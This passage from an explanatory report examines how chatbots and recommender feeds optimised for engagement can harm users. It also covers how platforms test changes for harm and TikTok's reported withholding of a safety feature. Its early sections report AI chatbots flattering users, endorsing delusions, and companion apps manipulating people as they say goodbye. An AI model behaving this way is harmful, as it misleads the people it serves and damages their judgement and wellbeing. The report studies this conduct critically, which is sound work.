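The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. The finding about heavy users is therefore only a correlation. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

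The evidence on delusions has a similar weakness. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. Endorsement may keep people talking, but people with strong delusions may also have more to say, and a long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to agree.

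The table compares what the researchers or companies assigned at random with what they measured.

| Evidence | Assigned at random | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o A/B test | Version of the model | Preference and daily return rose | Not measured |
| Claude ratings | Nothing | More thumbs-up | Potentially distorting conversations |
| Flattering advice | Approval or disapproval | Quality ratings and intention to return rose | Less willingness to make amends |
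| Companion apps | Type of farewell | More activity after goodbye | People felt manipulated |
| ChatGPT trial | Text or voice, and topic | Heavier use, by choice | Worse outcomes among heavy users |

Only the experiments on advice and farewells changed the behaviour in question and measured both its appeal and its harm. OpenAI's test had one advantage over the other studies, which was that it assigned real users to real versions of the product. It could have shown whether HH affected people's judgement or wellbeing if the company had measured either.

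### High engagement without measured harm

Chatbots that people enjoy can also do them good. In an earlier study that De Freitas and colleagues cite, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. For one of its datasets, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. The researchers fixed the length of each session, so a benefit in that dataset is not evidence that an hour would have been better than 15 minutes.

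Over longer periods the benefit may disappear. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term improvement in psychological health or wellbeing. Participants in the second trial nonetheless readily followed the AI's personal advice. People can use a chatbot often and act on its advice without becoming measurably happier. A company that read repeated use as proof of benefit would be wrong here too, although a lack of benefit isn't the same as harm.

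Warmth seems less risky than agreement. In one of the experiments on advice, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in the tone of a close friend and others in a neutral, machine-like tone. The friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. A chatbot could therefore be kind to someone who has behaved badly and still tell them to apologise.

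For most everyday tasks, the responses users approve of are probably also the ones that benefit them. The great majority of the Claude conversations showed no meaningful potential for distortion. Programmers soon find out whether their code runs, but someone who asks whether their sister is plotting against them may never find out for certain, and may rate the conversation highly if Claude says yes.

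## Adding other measures and testing before launch

A platform that can't rely on engagement alone can collect other evidence about its posts and test each change for harm before releasing it to all users. Cunningham and colleagues, who based their paper on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, judged surveys about individual posts and better quality ratings to be the most promising additions in the near term.

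### Quality ratings, surveys, controls and stated values

A *quality rating* is a score for an item that doesn't depend on who sees it. Google pays people to rate search results using written guidelines, and YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist. Some quality ratings are based on engagement. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that content with reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than content with reactions from one side. Rating content by its audience's political mix is less useful against a fake cancer cure, which people of any party may like.

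In an *item survey*, the platform asks a random sample of users about a post they have just seen. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants often found that users answered differently when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey had options running from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion.

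Some surveys come closer to measuring harm. *USM* (2024) describes a system that asks users in the feed about negative experiences, such as seeing inappropriate content, then predicts their answers and uses the predictions in ranking. These surveys can reveal harm that viewers notice, but someone who believes a false medical claim won't report a bad experience.

*User controls* are settings and buttons that change what a person sees. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) says that, where data on them exist, they are the most robust guide to what users value in the long term. But few people use them. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure is strong evidence of what most people want.

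People use controls more when they are easy to reach, like the small X on each Facebook post. In 2022, Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Ranking with a model that predicted negative reactions still raised "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3% and cut what the company called viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

Platforms could also ask people which values a feed should serve. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to build a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants gave weight to accuracy and diversity. They rated their feeds as more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement, and the sources in their feeds were more reliable. The researchers had selected people whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences,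 and no one used the resulting feeds day to day, so the study can suggest designs but doesn't show that such feeds would keep their readers.

### Meta's interest survey for Reels

A survey covers only a tiny share of views, so a platform has to predict how viewers would have answered for the rest. In January 2026, Meta described how it does this for Reels, Facebook's short videos.

Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. It gets thousands of answers a day and weights them, because some people are more likely than others to be asked or to answer. Suppose heavy users are 30% of the audience but give 60% of the answers, and they say 70% of videos match their interests while other users say 40% do. The raw average is 58%, but weighting each group by its share of the audience gives 49%.

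Next, Meta turns each score into a yes or no and trains a small model to predict it. The small model's inputs are the main ranking model's predictions, such as the chance that this user will like or share this video. Because the main model has already learned from an enormous number of reactions, the small one only has to learn how those predictions relate to interest, and it can learn a lot about that from a few thousand answers a day. For example, the small model might learn that a long predicted view with little chance of a share is a weak sign of interest.

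The small model can then score any video for any user. Meta modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low. It also uses the small model's predictions to train the models that collect candidate videos, so any mistake in those predictions spreads to earlier stages.

On survey answers, the new model did better than Meta's older rule for inferring interest.

| | Older rule | Survey model |
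|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos marked as a match that really were | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| True matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

More than a third of the videos the model marks as matches are not matches. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The rise in engagement is more informative than the improvement in survey ratings, which one would expect from a model trained on the same survey, but it again raises the question of what engagement is worth.

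Rule-breaking content fell by only 0.34%. If a million views had included 1,000 views of rule-breaking videos, the new system would have removed three or four of those 1,000. The survey measures interest rather than harm, and this result shows how much the two can differ. For example, a teenager with an eating disorder could truthfully answer that extreme diet videos match her interests "a great deal".

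### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a different question at Meta, asking users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They compared the answers with those to two other questions, using between 59,000 and 76,000 responses to each from 18 countries. The table shows how often a model correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day.

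| Information in the model | All users | Users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The interest question added almost nothing, although Meta says that ranking by predicted interest improved retention on Reels. Both can be true, because a person's answer about one video may do little to predict whether that person returns the next day, even if choosing every video better can change how they feel about the app.

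The researchers then trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video, and adjusted the ranking score according to the predicted probability, p, that the user would want to return:

- add α if p is above 0.76
- subtract β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38
- otherwise change nothing

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.8 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.2 loses 0.09, and one with p = 0.5 does not change. The researchers set the lower threshold so that about 60% of demotions would be correct. The remaining 40% or so would affect videos the user would have come back for.

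In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The paper also calls these changes percentage points, but they must be relative changes, because reports are too rare to fall by more than a point. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that users' interests and the platform's growth are naturally aligned.

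That claim goes further than the evidence. Their model already took negative feedback as an input, so complaints were likely to fall somewhat. The survey question is also about returning, so it forecasts engagement better but is no closer to a judgement about harm. A person who can't stop watching videos about grief may give the highest answer. The researchers acknowledge that a two-week test doesn't establish long-term value.

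### Why short tests favour engagement

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking improves retention. Meta's two tests now provide some. The older evidence on quality ratings shows how much the length of a test can matter.

For a random group of users, Facebook removed many of the quality terms from its ranking, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The early result also reversed when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and later exceeded that of the comparison group.

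Companies typically run launch tests for one or two weeks. At that length, both of these tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about long-term use. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, said it is hard to persuade a team to accept a change that hurts its current metrics but might pay off in two years.

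Even a long test of retention can miss hate speech and other sensitive material that keeps users coming back.

The number of users matters as well. An A/B test can miss a real change because chance variation hides it, and this happens much more easily with rare outcomes. For an outcome that affects a share p of users, the number needed in each group to detect a change of Δ is roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / Δ²

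The 16 comes from the usual error rates, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Outcome | Share of users | Change to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns each day | 50% | 1% (to 50.5%) | 160,000 |
| Suffers a certain harm | 0.1% | 10% (to 0.11%) | 1.6 million |
| Suffers a certain harm | 0.1% | 1% (to 0.101%) | 160 million |

Suppose a team runs the test with 160,000 users per group because that is usually enough to detect a 1% gain in daily return. The team should expect about 160 harmed users in the group with the old version and, if the new version raises harm by 10%, about 176 in the other group. But the difference between the groups varies by about 18 through chance alone, so the test would detect the rise only about one time in seven.

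These figures also hold only if the company can tell which users were harmed. If it has to ask users, and one in 100 answers, it needs 160 million users per group to detect the 10% rise.

### Harm limits, longer tests and expert review

A company can protect itself from this imbalance by setting a *harm limit*, the largest increase in harm it will accept, before it sees the results. It can then apply the limit leniently, blocking the launch only if harm rises by a statistically significant amount, or strictly, launching only if the test has ruled out an increase above the limit.

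The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the limit is a 10% increase, and 160 users come to harm in each group. The lenient rule allows the launch because the groups show no difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall to a 25% rise, so the strict rule blocks it. With 1.6 million users and 1,600 harmed in each group, the interval runs from about a 7% fall to a 7% rise, and both rules allow the launch.

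Under the lenient rule, platforms benefit from running small tests, since a test too small to detect harm will almost always pass. The strict rule is safer, but few platforms can spare 3.2 million users for each test. They can make it more practical by measuring something more common than harmed users, such as the share of views that are harmful, using audit samples from both versions. At a prevalence of 2.6%, detecting a 10% change takes about 60,000 labels per version. If three people spend a minute on each, that is 3,000 hours of work per version, so a company would probably reserve human labeling for major changes and use an automated judge, checked against human labels, for the rest.

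A company needs limits for the worst-affected users as well as for the average. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. They cite a change to YouTube's recommender designed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it. A company could set its limit for the worst-affected users in the same way.

To detect harm that builds up slowly, a company can launch a change but keep a small group on the old version for another six to twelve months. The questions it asks them should be narrow, because ranking changes usually move broad measures such as wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing after a six-month comparison. One workshop participant's platform reported that "a narrow scope works".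 For instance, a company can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers and measure the reduction. The questions also have to cover severity. Instagram found in 2020 that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but not less common, an improvement that would not have shown up in a simple count.

Experts can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure. They can read a few hundred posts or replies from each version, without knowing which is which, and describe anything that seems wrong. They see too few to estimate how common a problem is, and they will sometimes object to a harmless change of style. But their concerns should at least delay a launch until someone has investigated. OpenAI didn't delay its flattering GPT-4o update to investigate when testers said it felt slightly off.

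### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Even a change meant to help users needs testing, and the testing should continue after the change ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports what happened when a large Chinese video platform told users to go to bed.

For about a week in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities reminded viewers that it was late. It raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped doing so for each user once they had received one. Researchers Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others.

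During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, long after the promotion had ended.

The researchers think the recommender trained on users' responses to the campaign. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that those users liked them. When they watched the reminders, the recommender received new data on what held their attention and changed their feeds to match. In the following weeks, categories popular with fans of celebrity content took up more of the feed, with games up by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%, while the share of current affairs fell by 1.3%. Live-stream viewing, which the video ranker doesn't control, didn't change.

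This explanation fits the data better than the idea that people enjoyed the reminders, because the effect continued after the reminders stopped. But nobody observed the recommender updating itself, and two results are puzzling. Celebrity content's share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of games did. The effect also seems very large for so little exposure. Only about 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole increase, a single clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled night use among the additional people who received it.

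A platform could test this explanation by randomly splitting the users who receive such a campaign into two groups and excluding one group's reactions from training. If night use rose only in the group whose reactions were included, training on them would be the cause, and excluding them would fix the problem. Whatever the cause, a team that counted views of the reminders would have called the campaign a success. The study didn't measure sleep or wellbeing, so it doesn't show how much harm the extra hours did.

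### The safeguard TikTok reportedly withheld

The sleep experiment added something to some users' feeds. A harder case is when a company already has a safeguard and withholds it from some users to measure its effect.

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting, which could be harmful when people watch them repeatedly. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing a confidential TikTok document, that the company had kept this safeguard switched off for 10% of its American users, or about 15 million people. TikTok's system randomly assigned one of them, a 16-year-old boy in New York, to the comparison group in January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month.

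The document, a 2023 internal review, examined what the boy had watched. He saw more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). Of these, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle and 10% broke TikTok's rules on suicide and self-harm. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the review as saying that the safeguard had not applied to him "by design". The review described the decision about whom to leave out as a "delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure the effect on the number of daily active users.

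On 19 August, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to TikTok with 13 questions. They accepted that companies commonly test whether a feature works, but accused TikTok of "trying to put the price tag on safety". They asked whether it had considered excluding minors, whether it had assessed the risks beforehand, and which metrics it had used.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit, arguing that TikTok had given the comparison group an experience that was "less safe by design". A judge unsealed the new claims in October. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may continue to get the original version, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The company said that, like most others, it regularly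 tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

The lawsuit also alleges that in a 2023 test, TikTok gave thousands of people a version of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations, that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). These people allegedly believed they had reset their feeds, while TikTok compared them with people who had the working tool, looking at time on the app and the effect on advertising revenue. According to the lawsuit, a product manager objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

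These are still allegations, and one person's history can't show whether the safeguard would have prevented his death, or even how much it would have changed his feed. The about 750 videos that broke TikTok's rules should not have appeared in anyone's feed, with or without the experiment.

### When withholding a safeguard is defensible

Comparison groups teach companies things they can't easily learn otherwise. Without one, the sleep campaign would have looked harmless, and Facebook might never have discovered that its quality terms kept people on the site in the long run. Safeguards can also do harm. When researchers hid toxic posts from volunteers for six weeks, the volunteers became more anxious and depressed.

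The strongest case for withholding a safeguard is that nobody knows whether it works. Doctors accept comparison groups in medical trials for that reason, but they also obtain consent, watch for harm and stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. An experiment on a feed could follow the same rules. It would be much harder to defend if the risk were serious, children were included, or the company already had good evidence that the safeguard helped.

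It also matters how TikTok would have used the result. If it meant to keep the safeguard however much daily use fell, it had little need to measure the drop by leaving a comparison group without the safeguard. If it might have weakened the safeguard to recover lost use, the people in the comparison group bore a risk so that the company could weigh their safety against its growth. A more sympathetic possible explanation is that TikTok wanted to choose between two designs that protected people equally well, but then it could have compared those designs and left nobody unprotected.

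The group is also far larger than the platform needs to find out whether the safeguard breaks up runs of sad videos, because it can measure this directly in its own logs. Suppose 2% of users would have a week in which sad videos fill most of their viewing, and the safeguard cuts that share to 1.5%. By the formula above, about 12,500 users per group would be enough for a one-week test. If half of users return each day, comparing 15 million people with the other 135 million can detect a change in that rate of less than 0.1%. Rare outcomes such as suicide attempts would need a very large group, but a platform's logs don't record them.

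A company can reduce the risk further by first running the safeguard in the background and recording which videos it would have replaced, or by testing it on automated accounts. It can then introduce the safeguard to users in random order over a few weeks, so that those who get it later serve as a comparison for those who get it first, and everyone has it by the end. Minors and users who show signs of distress can get it from the first day. The result would then be less certain to apply to them, because a feature that works for adults in general may work differently for a depressed 15-year-old, but the company could still check their logs to see whether runs of sad videos had become shorter.

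It is easier to be honest with users when testing tools they choose to switch on. TikTok could have told some users that they would get Algo Refresh in two weeks and compared them with users who got it immediately. The users who were waiting would have known that their feeds had not changed and could have stopped scrolling.
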